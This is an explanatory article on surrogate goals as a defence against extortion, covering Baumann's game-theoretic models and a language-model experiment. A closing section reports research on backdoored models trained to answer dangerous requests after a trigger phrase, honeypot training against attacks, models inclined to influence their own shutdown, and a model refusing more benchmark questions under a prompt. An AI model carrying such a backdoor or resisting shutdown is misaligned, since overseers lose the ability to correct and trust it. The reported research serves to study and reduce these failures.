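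One method that Oesterheld and colleagues designed for language models works like a dormant surrogate goal. The system checks whether a situation contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If so, it replaces that threat with the ordinary threat that somebody would otherwise have made, then responds to the rewritten situation. If there is no surrogate threat, it responds to the original situation as though it had no surrogate goal.

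The model that makes the final decision sees only the rewritten threat. Oesterheld and colleagues were concerned that a model that knew about the surrogate goal would know that no real harm could come to its user, and might therefore give in less often. The separation also means that no one has to decide in advance exactly how bad every possible surrogate threat is, because the system handles each one like the threat it replaces. But if the rewriting is wrong, for example if it turns a threat to burn $100 into a threat to burn down a house, the response will be wrong too.

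The first check is easier than general threat detection because it only has to identify threats against one known surrogate goal, such as threats to burn money, and can ignore all other threats and offers. It still has to distinguish someone who burns money to pressure the agent from someone who would have burned it anyway.

### Several targets with a shared goal

Now suppose that Alice's relatives also want her to live, and that each of them adopts a different surrogate goal without consulting the others. Bob can pressure Alice by threatening to make her platinum sphere, but her relatives don't care about the sphere. If he threatens to kill her, he pressures the whole family.

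Suppose Alice counts her death as a loss of 100 and her sister counts it as a loss of 60. At P = 30%, Alice would pay up to 30 to prevent it and her sister up to 18. Bob can demand a total of 48 by threatening Alice's life but only 30 by threatening her sphere. He could also threaten the sister's surrogate goal, but then he would have two threats to carry out instead of one. So Bob may still prefer to threaten murder, even though each surrogate goal might have worked well if only one member of the family had been a target.

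The sisters could solve this problem by choosing the same surrogate goal and caring about it in the same proportions. Sharing a surrogate goal doesn't suit everyone, though. Suppose Alice's neighbour doesn't care whether she lives, so Bob can't get anything from him by threatening her. If the neighbour then adopts her platinum sphere as his own surrogate goal, threats meant for Alice will start to cost him money.

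Baumann proposes that the agents use a common rule for choosing surrogate goals, so that the surrogates are as similar to one another as the original goals were. In mathematical terms, the rule would be an isometric mapping, which preserves distances. If d(a, b) is the distance between the goals a and b, and f(a) is the surrogate for a, then

d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b)

for every pair of goals. Identical goals get identical surrogates, and goals that differ slightly get surrogates that differ slightly.

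Baumann doesn't specify how to measure the distance between goals, but a shared list can illustrate the idea. Suppose everyone agrees that a sphere of 42.82 cm stands for Alice's life and a sphere of 50 cm stands for the family house. Each person dislikes a sphere exactly as much as they would dislike losing what it stands for.

| | Alice's life, or the 42.82 cm sphere | The house, or the 50 cm sphere |
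|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 20 |
| Her sister | 60 | 20 |
| The neighbour | 0 | 5 |

The values the sisters place on Alice's life differ by 40, but they agree about the house. Their values for the spheres differ in the same way. At P = 30%, Bob can now demand 48 by threatening to make the 42.82 cm sphere, as much as he could get by threatening to kill Alice. The neighbour ignores this threat, as he would have ignored the original one.

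Someone still has to write the list of objects, and all the agents have to use it. The choice of object is arbitrary, so agents who cannot communicate have no obvious way to arrive at the same one. They would be very unlikely to all choose a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across, for example. Agents who want different surrogate goals can use long random numbers to pick them, but agents who want the same goal need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without talking to one another.

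Even if they agree on a list, some may want to depart from it. Baumann suggests that an agent might choose a less common surrogate goal so that fewer threats affect it and it wastes fewer resources responding. Alice's sister could secretly stop caring about the 42.82 cm sphere. If Bob kept threatening to make it, she would save up to 18 each time while Alice still benefited from the surrogate.

But if Bob noticed, threatening the sphere could get him only 30, while threatening Alice's life could still get him 48. He would then have a reason to return to the death threat, which is bad for the sister too. In a family of two, this might be enough to keep her from dropping the surrogate goal. In a group of 1,000 people who share the goal, one person dropping it would barely affect what Bob can demand, so each member would be more tempted to do so. If enough of them did, the surrogate goal would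 stop protecting anyone.

An agent might also depart from the list by choosing a very common surrogate goal, if the agents who share that goal are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. Baumann doesn't predict which incentive would be stronger, because he thinks threats among many agents are still too poorly understood.

### Two variants

A platinum sphere is harmless but has no value to the agent. Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by the agent's original standards. The agent would pick an outcome that is ideal or nearly so by those standards and adopt the goal of preventing it. A threatener who carried out his threat would then bring about that outcome.

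Suppose a new hospital would serve Alice's original goals very well. Bob tells her he will build one unless she pays him 10. Alice acts on U', so she treats this like a threat to kill her and pays if P is above 10%. If she refuses and Bob builds the hospital, she gains 50 as measured by U.

Alice can't always oppose hospitals, so the aversion has to be dormant, and a mistake by her threat detector becomes more serious. If someone offers to build a hospital for ordinary reasons and V switches on, Alice may pay to stop it. People rarely want platinum spheres of one exact size for their own sake, but many people want hospitals. Anyone who already planned to build a hospital could present the plan to Alice as a threat. Since they really would build it, P would be close to 100%, and they could demand nearly 100 from her.

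Building a hospital also costs far more than most crimes, so Bob may prefer to threaten something cheaper. To make the hospital an equally good target, Alice would have to care about it even more than about her life. Baumann calls this variant "particularly brittle", though he thinks it would be a surprisingly strong result if it worked.

A commenter on Baumann's post describes a version that interferes less with the agent's ordinary goals. The agent regards a nearly ideal world as terrible if it contains the platinum sphere, but doesn't mind the sphere in any other world. It can still work towards an ideal world, as long as it keeps the sphere out. To carry out a threat, though, Bob would have to create a nearly ideal world and put a sphere in it, which most extortionists couldn't do.

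The same commenter would leave this idea to an advanced AI system that already understands human values well, and which might be able to think of it without help. The commenter sees a danger in giving the necessary information to an early AI system with a limited task, because a description of human values detailed enough to identify a nearly ideal world would also be enough to identify the worst possible one.

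In the other variant, Alice doesn't have to specify the surrogate goal. She could announce that she cares about whatever surrogate goal she would choose if she could work out all the details. Baumann takes the idea from indirect normativity, the proposal to define an agent's ethical goals indirectly, for example as what it would care about after a century of reflection.

But Bob can't threaten a goal unless he knows what it is. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice would settle on the platinum sphere. At P = 30%, he can demand 30 by threatening to make it, but he expects the threat to work only half the time, so it is worth 15 on average. Threatening her life is worth the full 30, so he will go back to that unless threatening the surrogate has some other advantage. If Alice cared twice as much about the correct surrogate, Bob could demand 60 whenever he guessed right, and the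 two threats would again be worth the same on average.

Baumann calls this kind of compensation speculative. Without it, the variant works only if the threatener can find out which surrogate goal the agent would choose, or expects to be able to find out later. With an indirect definition, both sides therefore still have to do the difficult work of choosing a suitable surrogate goal, and they have to reach the same answer.

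## When an extortionist would switch targets

Alice's platinum sphere protects her only if Bob threatens it instead of her life, and he chooses between the two threats based on what he believes she values. Her actual values determine how she responds, but he must make his threat before he sees her response. Suppose he demands 10 and Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that he is serious. The table gives the results by her original standards, U.

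| | Bob believes that she minds the sphere | Bob doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has really changed | He threatens to make the sphere, and she pays 10 | He threatens her life, and she pays 10 |
| Alice is pretending | He threatens to make the sphere, and she refuses and loses nothing | He threatens her life, and she pays 10 |

Whatever Bob believes, Alice does at least as well by pretending to change her values as by really changing them. But Baumann warns that if she only pretends, Bob might see through it and go back to threatening her life.

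Bob also has to believe that Alice cares enough about the sphere. Oesterheld and colleagues require the threatener to trust that the agent cares as much about the surrogate goal as about the original one. If Bob is sure that Alice dislikes the sphere but thinks she minds it less than death, he will keep threatening her life, even if she actually minds both equally.

Baumann also thinks it is easier for Alice to announce the change before making it. Once she has changed, she has a strong incentive to keep her new goal secret, because anyone who learns about it might threaten it. She has fairly little reason to hide it from Bob, because he would otherwise threaten her life, which is equally bad under U'. She has more reason to hide it from people who could never have hurt her but can get platinum. If she announces the change in advance, Bob still has to find out whether she made it.

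### Conduct as evidence

People learn what others value largely by watching what they do. Bob can tell that Alice wants to live because she wears a seat belt, sees a doctor when she is ill and keeps away from cliff edges. Baumann points out that this is a problem for surrogate goals. A good surrogate goal should not interfere with an agent's other goals, so it leaves no trace in ordinary behavior. If behavior is the main evidence about values, a surrogate goal cannot be both credible and free of interference.

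Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice's announcement is honest. He watches her for a year, and she does nothing about platinum. An honest Alice would have ignored platinum because the sphere is so unlikely to appear, and a dishonest one because she doesn't care about it, so Bob's estimate is still 20%.

At P = 30%, threatening to make the sphere is then worth 6 to Bob on average, compared with 30 for threatening Alice's life. For the two threats to be worth the same to him, Alice would have to mind the sphere five times as much as death. If she really did, Bob could demand up to 150 from her.

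Alice could instead spend money on her new goal to show that it is real, for example by paying guards to watch platinum refineries. Baumann mentions this option and notes that it wastes resources. It may also fail to persuade Bob, because a pretender can hire the same guards. A pretender has more to gain from being believed than someone who really holds the goal, since she avoids both the ransom and the harm. The spending is good evidence only if Bob thinks a pretender would have stopped sooner, or if Alice doesn't know he is watching.

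An artificial agent's surrogate goal can be equally hard to observe. Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models a surrogate goal, an aversion to burning money, and tested how much it changed their decisions in situations without threats. With the method that interfered least, the change was at most about 1 to 5%, depending on the model. This is good for the agent's owner, but an outsider who watched only the agent's ordinary decisions would struggle to tell that it had a surrogate goal.

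Alice's response to actual threats to make the sphere is better evidence of whether she has the surrogate goal, and it doesn't conflict with non-interference, which concerns only how she acts the rest of the time. If ten people have threatened to make the sphere and she has paid as often as people pay to save their lives, Bob can be fairly confident that the goal is real. But the first person to try this risks wasting a threat on a goal that may not exist, when a death threat would be much more likely to work.

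### Goals that others can inspect

Baumann hopes advanced AI systems can avoid this conflict because others may be able to examine an AI's goals directly. Developers could make a system's goals transparent to everyone, or a threatener could run a faithful simulation of the system. Developers could also build in the surrogate goal from the start, so nobody would need to check whether the system had later changed.

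Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) are more cautious in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. They think that proving a representative follows an altered utility function requires its decision-making to be highly transparent. They consider this sometimes achievable, but it seems out of reach when the people whose interests are at stake make the decisions in their own minds.

An alternative is to make promises that others can check afterwards by observing what happened. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce such promises. A country's promise not to send its navy into a disputed seaway is easy to check, but a promise to treat the sphere like death is much harder. If Alice refuses to pay when Bob threatens to make the sphere, nobody can observe whether she would also have refused if he had threatened her life.

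Inspecting her goals would address this problem, because it would show how she weighs the two threats before anyone makes either. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni asks, without settling the question, whether this could be an advantage of surrogate goals over other ways of making conflict less harmful. Some of those require each side to verify exactly how the other would have bargained in different circumstances. If people handed all their bargaining to an AI system with a surrogate goal, others might only need to verify the goal.

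Transparency can also help the extortionist. If Bob can read that Alice counts her death as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a 30% chance that he is serious, he knows that she would pay up to 30 and has no reason to settle for 10. An inspection that showed only that the two goals have equal weight would avoid this, because Bob doesn't need to know how large the weight is. But any inspection requires access to the agent, which a distant threatener may not have.

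### What only the threatener knows

Suppose the inspection works and Bob is certain that Alice minds the sphere as much as death. He might still prefer to threaten her life, for reasons she can't see. For example, she estimates that killing her would leave him worse off by 20 units and making the sphere would leave him worse off by 18, so she expects him to switch. But Bob has a friend in the police, so killing her would leave him worse off by only 5.

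Baumann models this by giving the threatener two private payoffs, θO for carrying out a threat against the original goal and θS for carrying out a threat against the surrogate. In the example, θO is −5 and θS is −18. The threatener chooses the surrogate if

θS > θO

Let p be the probability that Bob carries out whatever threat he makes, and let T be the harm to Alice if he carries out a threat against her life. When he switches, she avoids an expected loss of p·T. Writing Pr for "the probability that", the expected gain from the surrogate goal is

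p · T · Pr(θS > θO)

Switching also puts Bob in a stronger bargaining position, because carrying out the new threat would hurt him less. To estimate how much Alice loses as a result, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which predicts that two parties will reach the deal that maximises the product of their gains relative to what each would get without a deal.

Let α, a number between 0 and 1, represent how credible the threat is, and let θ be Bob's payoff from carrying it out. Without a deal, Alice can expect −αT and Bob can expect αθ. If she pays him R, her gain over having no deal is αT − R and his is R − αθ. The product of the two gains is zero at R = αT and at R = αθ, and it is largest halfway between them, so

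R = α(T + θ)/2

If T is 100 and α is 0.5, a Bob who would lose 20 by carrying out the threat gets 20. If he would lose only 10, he gets 22.5. In general, switching raises the payment by half of α times the difference between θS and θO. If he doesn't switch, the payment stays the same. Alice's expected loss of bargaining power is therefore

α · E[(θS − θO)+]/2

where E means the average over everything that Bob's private payoffs might be, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

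In Baumann's example, the two payoffs vary independently and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of θS is higher than the average of θO by μ. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the chance that Bob switches is Φ(μ/√2), and the expected excess is

E[(θS − θO)+] = μ · Φ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π

Suppose that T = 100, p = 0.05 and α = 0.5, and that each payoff has a standard deviation of 20. With these values, Alice's gain is 5 times the switching chance, and her loss is 5 times the expected excess.

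| μ, in standard deviations | Chance that Bob switches | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Alice's gain | Alice's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 24% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Making the surrogate more attractive to Bob raises both the gain and the loss, but the gain can never exceed 5, the total expected harm, while the loss keeps growing. Baumann concludes that, with private information, Alice cannot both have a high chance of deflecting threats and make the bargaining loss as small as she likes.

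He adds that, for some values of T, p and α, adopting a surrogate goal may not benefit Alice at any value of μ. The table is evidence against this, since Alice comes out slightly ahead at μ = −1, where the sphere is usually the worse threat for Bob. Bob then switches only in the unusual cases where the sphere suits him better, and mostly by a small amount, so his bargaining position hardly improves. With normal distributions, Alice's gain always exceeds her loss at some negative μ, because Bob's average advantage when he switches shrinks towards zero as μ falls, while each switch still saves Alice p·T.

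But the benefit can be tiny. With these numbers, her net gain is at most about 0.2, at a μ of roughly −1.25, out of an expected harm of 5. If setting up the surrogate goal makes her lose more than this gain, Baumann's remark is correct in practice. If the threatened harm T is instead 1,000 and nothing else changes, a μ of 2 brings a gain of 46 for the same loss of 10. This fits his view that surrogate goals could still be worthwhile when T is large.

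### Who actually switches

The formula for the gain treats p as fixed, but in the threat game Bob carries out a threat only if his payoff from doing so is zero or more. Suppose θO and θS both have a mean of −33 and a standard deviation of 20. The chance that θO is zero or more is then about 5%, which matches the value of p above. But a Bob in that 5% has unusually little to lose by committing murder, so he is unlikely to find the sphere even more attractive. If the two payoffs are independent, only about one in forty of these dangerous threateners would switch. Half of all threateners switch at μ = 0, but almost all of those who switch would never have killed Alice anyway, so her gain is about 0.1 instead of 2.5.

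A more attractive surrogate also makes Bob more likely to carry out his threat. If the average of θS rises by one standard deviation, from −33 to −13, the chance that θS is zero or more rises from 5% to 26%. Alice would refuse a demand of 10 at 5% but pay it at 26%. A loss formula with a fixed α leaves out these extra ransoms. Baumann says that the right disagreement point is debatable and that he is mainly interested in the general shape of the results.

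Assuming the two payoffs are independent is probably too pessimistic, though. The main reason Bob might want to carry out a threat is his reputation, and he may gain as much respect by making the sphere as by killing Alice. Factors that affect both payoffs equally don't change how they compare.

Suppose these shared reasons account for almost all the variation in Bob's payoffs, and the part specific to each threat has a standard deviation of only 2. If the sphere has an average advantage of 4, he switches 92% of the time, as in the last row of the table. Alice's gain is again 4.6, but her loss is only 1.0. Even the threateners who would have killed her switch about 90% of the time.

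Whatever Alice can't observe about Bob should therefore affect threats against the surrogate in the same way as threats against her original goal. Burning money works well as a substitute for hostile advertisements because the threatener spends the same $100 either way, so the target doesn't need to know how badly the threatener needs the money. The platinum sphere works less well, since Alice may not know whether Bob has a cheap source of platinum or how much he fears a murder charge.

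### When the threatener is unsure too

So far Bob has known exactly what each threat would cost him. He may also be unsure how well a threat would work, especially against a goal as unfamiliar as Alice's sphere. Baumann studies this in a separate model, using the measure of vulnerability from the previous section. Let Xi be the vulnerability of the initial goal and Xs that of the surrogate, both as Bob estimates them, and let B(x) be the benefit to Bob of threatening a goal with vulnerability x. He threatens the surrogate if

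E[B(Xs)] > E[B(Xi)]

If an extortionist knows exactly how vulnerable the original and surrogate goals are, he will switch to the surrogate when it is even slightly more vulnerable. If he is uncertain and his benefit is proportional to vulnerability, he compares the average vulnerability of each goal. But a cautious extortionist may avoid the surrogate even when its average is higher.

For example, Baumann considers a threatener whose benefit from threatening a goal with vulnerability x is 1 − 1/x. This threatener does very badly if the goal turns out to be almost invulnerable and gains little from extra vulnerability once it is high. Suppose Bob has this benefit function and is certain that the vulnerability of Alice's life is 1, but thinks the sphere's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The sphere's average vulnerability is higher, at 1.25. But threatening to make the sphere has an average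 benefit of −0.25 (either −1 or 0.5), while threatening Alice's life has a benefit of 0, so Bob threatens her life.

Baumann then assumes that both estimates, Xi and Xs, have log-normal distributions, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is plausible for a quantity that is the product of many independent factors. The logarithms have averages μi and μs and standard deviations σi and σs. The median of each estimate is e^μ, and σ measures how unsure Bob is. At σ = 0.2, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.2 of the median. At σ = 1, the factor is 2.7.

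For a log-normal X, the average of 1/X is e^(−μ + σ²/2). A threatener with the benefit 1 − 1/x wants this average to be as low as possible, so he chooses the surrogate if

μs − σs²/2 > μi − σi²/2

Bob probably knows much more about Alice's wish to live than about her feelings towards platinum. If σi is 0.2 and σs is 1, then μs has to exceed μi by (1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.48, so the surrogate's median vulnerability must be about 1.6 (e^0.48) times the original goal's.

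Baumann also considers threateners whose benefit is x^a, for some positive a. They choose the surrogate if μs + aσs²/2 > μi + aσi²/2, so uncertainty about the surrogate makes it more attractive to them. The table shows how vulnerable the surrogate has to be for different threateners to choose it, as a multiple of the original goal's vulnerability, using the same σi and σs.

| Bob's benefit | Median needed | Average needed |
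|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| x^a, with a close to zero | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 − 1/x | 1.6 | 2.6 |

A Bob who likes long shots would switch even if the sphere were usually a much weaker target than Alice's life. The most cautious Bob in the table needs the sphere to be 2.6 times as vulnerable as her life on average. No surrogate would make every possible threatener switch because, as Baumann notes, some will still prefer the original goal if there is any chance that the surrogate is less vulnerable.

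Alice can raise μs by making herself care more about the sphere, but σs describes Bob's uncertainty and is harder for her to control. If she could reduce σs from 1 to 0.5, the median needed for the most cautious Bob to switch targets would fall from 1.6 to 1.1 times the original goal's. If σs were 2, it would rise to 7 times. Baumann doesn't model how much this extra vulnerability would harm Alice, and he says it isn't clear whether real threateners have preferences and beliefs that make the trade-off this severe.

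The log-normal distribution also leaves out the possibility that Alice is lying, because it never gives a vulnerability of exactly zero. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that her aversion to the sphere is fake. If his benefit is proportional to vulnerability, she can offset this by making the sphere 1.25 times as vulnerable when the aversion is real. But if his benefit is 1 − 1/x, any chance of zero vulnerability makes the expected benefit infinitely negative. Real threateners don't lose an infinite amount by wasting a threat, but one who loses a lot may refuse to switch until Alice proves that the goal is real, however much she says she cares about it.

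## A test with language-model agents

An agent must have a surrogate goal before anyone can prove to a threatener that it has one. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving language models such a goal and published their results in April 2026. They knew of no earlier experiment on surrogate goals. The surrogate goal they used was to prevent threateners from burning their own money.

A method succeeds if the agent gives in to a burning threat exactly as often as it would to the matching ordinary threat. If it gives in to an ordinary threat 30% of the time, it should also give in 30% of the time when the threatener threatens to burn the same amount of money instead.

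### The scenarios

One of the 101 scenarios concerns David, who owns a small restaurant. A fraudulent company called ScamCo offered him a listing in its online business directory for a large fee, and he declined. He knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. The dollar amounts are left blank in the scenario, so suppose the listing costs $500 and the rumours would cost ScamCo $1,000.

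In the story's ordinary ending, ScamCo phones David and threatens to spread the rumours unless he buys the listing. In the surrogate ending, it instead threatens to burn $1,000 of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless ending, in which the threatener promises to spend the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas. The agent advises David either to give in or to refuse.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the scenarios by imitating examples. People then reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them. In one of the examples, an airline wants Miami's airport to cut its landing fees by $30,000 and threatens to cancel a route. Cancelling would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. An agent with the surrogate goal must therefore treat burning $100,000 as a loss of $6.5 million.

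Two behaviors of the models nearly undermined the experiment. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to install, since the agent only has to ignore threats to burn money too. Models also gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as with ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this comes from the models' training text. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread otherwise, he probably has some reason to think the other person would mind.

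The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, and included examples of both. This produced a useful mixture of responses, but it also means that the instructions partly determined the "default behavior" in the experiment. The results show how well each method preserves a given way of responding to extortion, but they show little about how these models would respond without the instructions.

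### Four ways to install the goal

The simplest method was to give the model written instructions, called a prompt, along with the scenario. The prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 the same as one spending $1,000 to harm the user. It also gave short examples of burning threats, other threats and harmless remarks.

The second method was the three-step procedure of detection, translation and response described earlier. In the detection step, the model checks whether there is a coercive threat, whether it involves burning banknotes, and whether the notes belong to the threatener. For David, the translation step would turn the burning of $1,000 back into $1,000 worth of rumours. The model must leave everything else unchanged, including any hint that ScamCo is bluffing.

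Each step takes place in a separate context that contains only the text for that step. If detection and translation are perfect, the text in the last step is the same as it would be for an ordinary threat, so the chance of giving in must also be the same. If the model worked through all three steps in one answer, the burning threat and the explanation of surrogate goals would still be in its context when it made the decision. The information that no real harm could follow might then affect the decision. The style of the explanation might also affect it, because language models continue text in the style in which it began, and a passage about game theory could lead to a more game-theoretic decision.

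The third method kept the three steps, but Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned the translator by training an existing model further on 71 pairs of burning threats and ordinary threats. They kept another 30 pairs for testing.

The last method was to fine-tune the agent itself, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In the most direct version, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to respond to burning threats with the responses it had given to the matching ordinary threats. This worked surprisingly well, even though the responses included the model's written reasoning, which might have confused it by teaching it to reason about rumours when the threat was to burn money. The researchers also trained the model to keep its old responses to ordinary threats and to refuse pointless ones.

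In other versions the responses came from GPT-4, a more capable model. GPT-4 gives in to threats at different rates than GPT-3.5, so the researchers had to discard some of its answers to match the rates. If GPT-3.5 gave in to a threat 20% of the time and GPT-4 gave in 50% of the time, they would keep all of GPT-4's refusals and discard most of its concessions, so that 20% of the remaining answers were concessions. GPT-3.5 still did better after training on its own answers than on GPT-4's.

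### How closely the responses matched

Measuring the match is difficult because a model may answer differently each time. Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each version of a scenario. If a model gives in to each threat exactly half the time, two samples of 20 will still typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance, so even a perfect method would appear inaccurate. To correct for this, they squared the difference for each scenario, subtracted the amount expected by chance, and averaged the results. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

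| Method | Match to ordinary threats | Pointless threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse | Varies by model | Over 10% |
| Plain prompt with written reasoning | Much worse | Varies by model | Just over 5% |
| Three steps in separate contexts | Close second | Good | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | Best | Generally good | About 9% |

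The plain prompt did much worse than the other methods on every model. It also changed how the agents responded to ordinary threats, although a surrogate goal should not affect those responses. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed them.

The plain prompt's problems may come partly from the test's design. The general instructions list examples of threats to ignore, including threats to waste one's own resources on useless actions, and burning money fits that description. The surrogate-goal prompt overrides these instructions, but the model still has to handle the contradiction. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision never sees a burning threat, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

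The three-step method failed in a different way on GPT-3.5, which gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It often refused to do the translation, perhaps because this step requires writing out a threat to hurt someone. If it refused the nastiest threats most often, the remaining 55 scenarios are easier than the full set. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so the narrow lead of end-to-end fine-tuning over the basic three-step method does not come from a clean comparison on one model.

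An average squared difference can hide a bad failure. A value of 0.001 could mean that the agent was off by 3 percentage points in every scenario, or by 32 in one scenario and zero in the other hundred. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, which matters a great deal to a threatener. If an agent gives in to ordinary threats 30% of the time and to burning threats 27% of the time, a demand for $1,000 brings in an average of $300 with an ordinary threat and $270 with a burning threat, so a threatener who was otherwise indifferent would go back to ordinary threats.

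Detecting such a small gap reliably would take about 3,500 attempts of each kind, so most extortionists would never notice it, though someone who could run a copy of the agent might. Baumann and the Center on Long-Term Risk would make the surrogate goal slightly more attractive to threaten, which could offset an error of this size. Oesterheld and colleagues left out this margin and aimed for an exact match, which they considered harder to achieve.

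### Side effects

An agent with this surrogate goal should not try to save money from burning when no threat is involved. To check this, Oesterheld and colleagues used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In 950 the fire would be an accident, and in 266 somebody meant to burn the money, most often as performance art. A few were deliberately confusing, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash.

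The three-step method changed the agents' choices least. In principle it should change nothing here, so any real change must come from false alarms. The fine-tuned models behind the 9% figure also received the plain prompt, so the training may not have caused all of the change. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable for most purposes. The plain prompt caused a change that large when models answered without written reasoning.

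The researchers also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on the scores. The effect of the plain prompt depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of the ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while the scores of the similarly capable GPT-4 did not fall. Using a more capable model therefore does not necessarily make such a prompt safer.

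Another test measured changes in the models' expressed attitudes, such as a desire for power or a willingness to defer to experts. Hardly any opinions changed, but this is weak evidence because the models refused to answer so often that only 197 of the 2,200 sampled statements were usable. Of those, 45 concerned deference to experts and none concerned the desire for wealth, which is especially worth checking in an agent that has just learned to care about money being burned.

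### From the scenarios to real extortion

The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and Oesterheld and colleagues did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before they published. Newer models may well translate threats more accurately, but several limits of the test don't depend on the models' age.

Most importantly, the scenarios contain no live threatener. The scenario's text determines whether ScamCo threatens to spread rumours or burn money, so the experiment shows how an agent reacts to a deflected threat, but not whether a real threatener would switch to burning money. It also doesn't test whether outsiders would believe in the goal, or how the agent would handle a threatener who tried to confuse it. The detection step looks for threats to burn banknotes that belong to the threatener, so it could miss a threat to destroy cryptocurrency. The agent would then probably treat the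 threat as pointless and refuse, and ScamCo might conclude that only rumours work.

Each threat to burn money also has an obvious ordinary counterpart. David's scenario mentions the price of spreading rumours before ScamCo makes any threat, which gives the translator a strong clue to the counterpart. If a stranger threatened to burn $1,000 without such background, the translator would have to guess what else he could have done with the money.

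Finally, the agent in the test can only give in or refuse. In reality, David could respond to the rumours with advertisements praising his restaurant, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues raise this problem and also note that some threats involve a third party who would not care about the burning. They suggest judging future agents by how much others can extract from them with each kind of threat. This would address both problems because it compares final results and does not require a matching response to every move.

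No later test of surrogate goals on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to evaluate current models on safe Pareto improvements, the wider family of ideas that includes surrogate goals. It wants to test, for example, whether models rush into irreversible commitments that would rule out such arrangements. It plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material, but they call this evidence anecdotal. The three-step method depends less on such reasoning than the plain prompt does, because the model only has to recognise a burning threat, rewrite a paragraph and answer an ordinary question.

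### Training models to fail less severely

Bargaining will sometimes fail, and a surrogate goal is meant to limit the harm when it does. Some researchers have applied similar thinking to failures of AI training. In *Plan B*, a talk about work he did at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stastny (2025) started from the possibility that developers will fail to give an AI system the goals they intended. Some bad goals are worse than others, and it may be possible to steer a system away from the worst ones even when nobody can fix it completely.

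In his first experiment, he trained GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared, then trained it to write in lower case on requests without the trigger. In one version, the model still gave this answer when the trigger appeared, but about half the time it did so in lower case, which it had never done before. The second round of training had changed the details of the bad behavior without removing it. In some other versions, the bad behavior disappeared.

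The main experiment used three open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Stastny first trained them to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, unless a trigger was present, in which case they were to give useful answers. He then trained them without the trigger on a ranking that put refusals first, useless answers second and useful answers last. He also included examples that rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, so that the models wouldn't become useless in general.

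Ordinary safety training, which only taught the models to prefer refusing, barely changed their behavior when the trigger appeared. After training on the full ranking, the models still complied with many dangerous requests, but far fewer of their answers were useful, though some were still harmful. The models also refused somewhat less often overall, because the training sometimes rewarded them for complying with useless answers.

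Training a model on surprising text can disrupt many kinds of behavior, so the improvement might have come simply from the useless answers damaging the link between the trigger and the harmful answers. To check, Stastny trained models to rank refusals in German above harmful answers. This worked well at first, but his English refusals had all used one stock sentence, which made the German ones especially surprising. When he used more natural refusals, the German version still beat ordinary safety training but did worse than the full ranking, so disruption probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

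*Training with Honeypots*, a 2026 paper, gives the approach further support. Its honeypots are answers that automated safety checkers flag as harmful but that wouldn't help anyone do harm. Across several models and kinds of attack, training with them reduced the average number of successful attacks and made the harmful-looking answers that still got through less useful. The models performed about as well as before on normal tasks. Counting successful attacks would not reveal the second improvement, because a vague answer counts the same as a working recipe.

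*Towards Shutdownable Agents* tries to limit the damage from a badly trained agent by making it less inclined to interfere with its own shutdown. Training with a method called DReST reduced the average probability that a language model would give something up to influence when it was shut down, from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. But an average probability of 0.30 is still high if a single attempt could do serious harm.

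All these methods change what one system does, so unlike a surrogate goal they don't depend on an extortionist choosing a different target. They also share a weakness in that their tests used bad behavior much simpler than a determined agent's goals. Stastny thinks his method works on details that matter little to the model. He expects that a model would eventually become resistant if someone retrained it to give useful answers after each round of his training.

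That matters for the application closest to extortion, which is making AI systems less spiteful towards one another. Stastny suggested using the same kind of training for this, though he had not tried it and had no plans to. In the threat game, a spiteful threatener may have a positive θ even without a reputation to protect, because she values hurting the target. Making her less spiteful would lower the chance that she carries out a threat after a refusal, whether or not her target has a surrogate goal. But if spite is one of her strongest motives, it may also be one of the hardest to train away.

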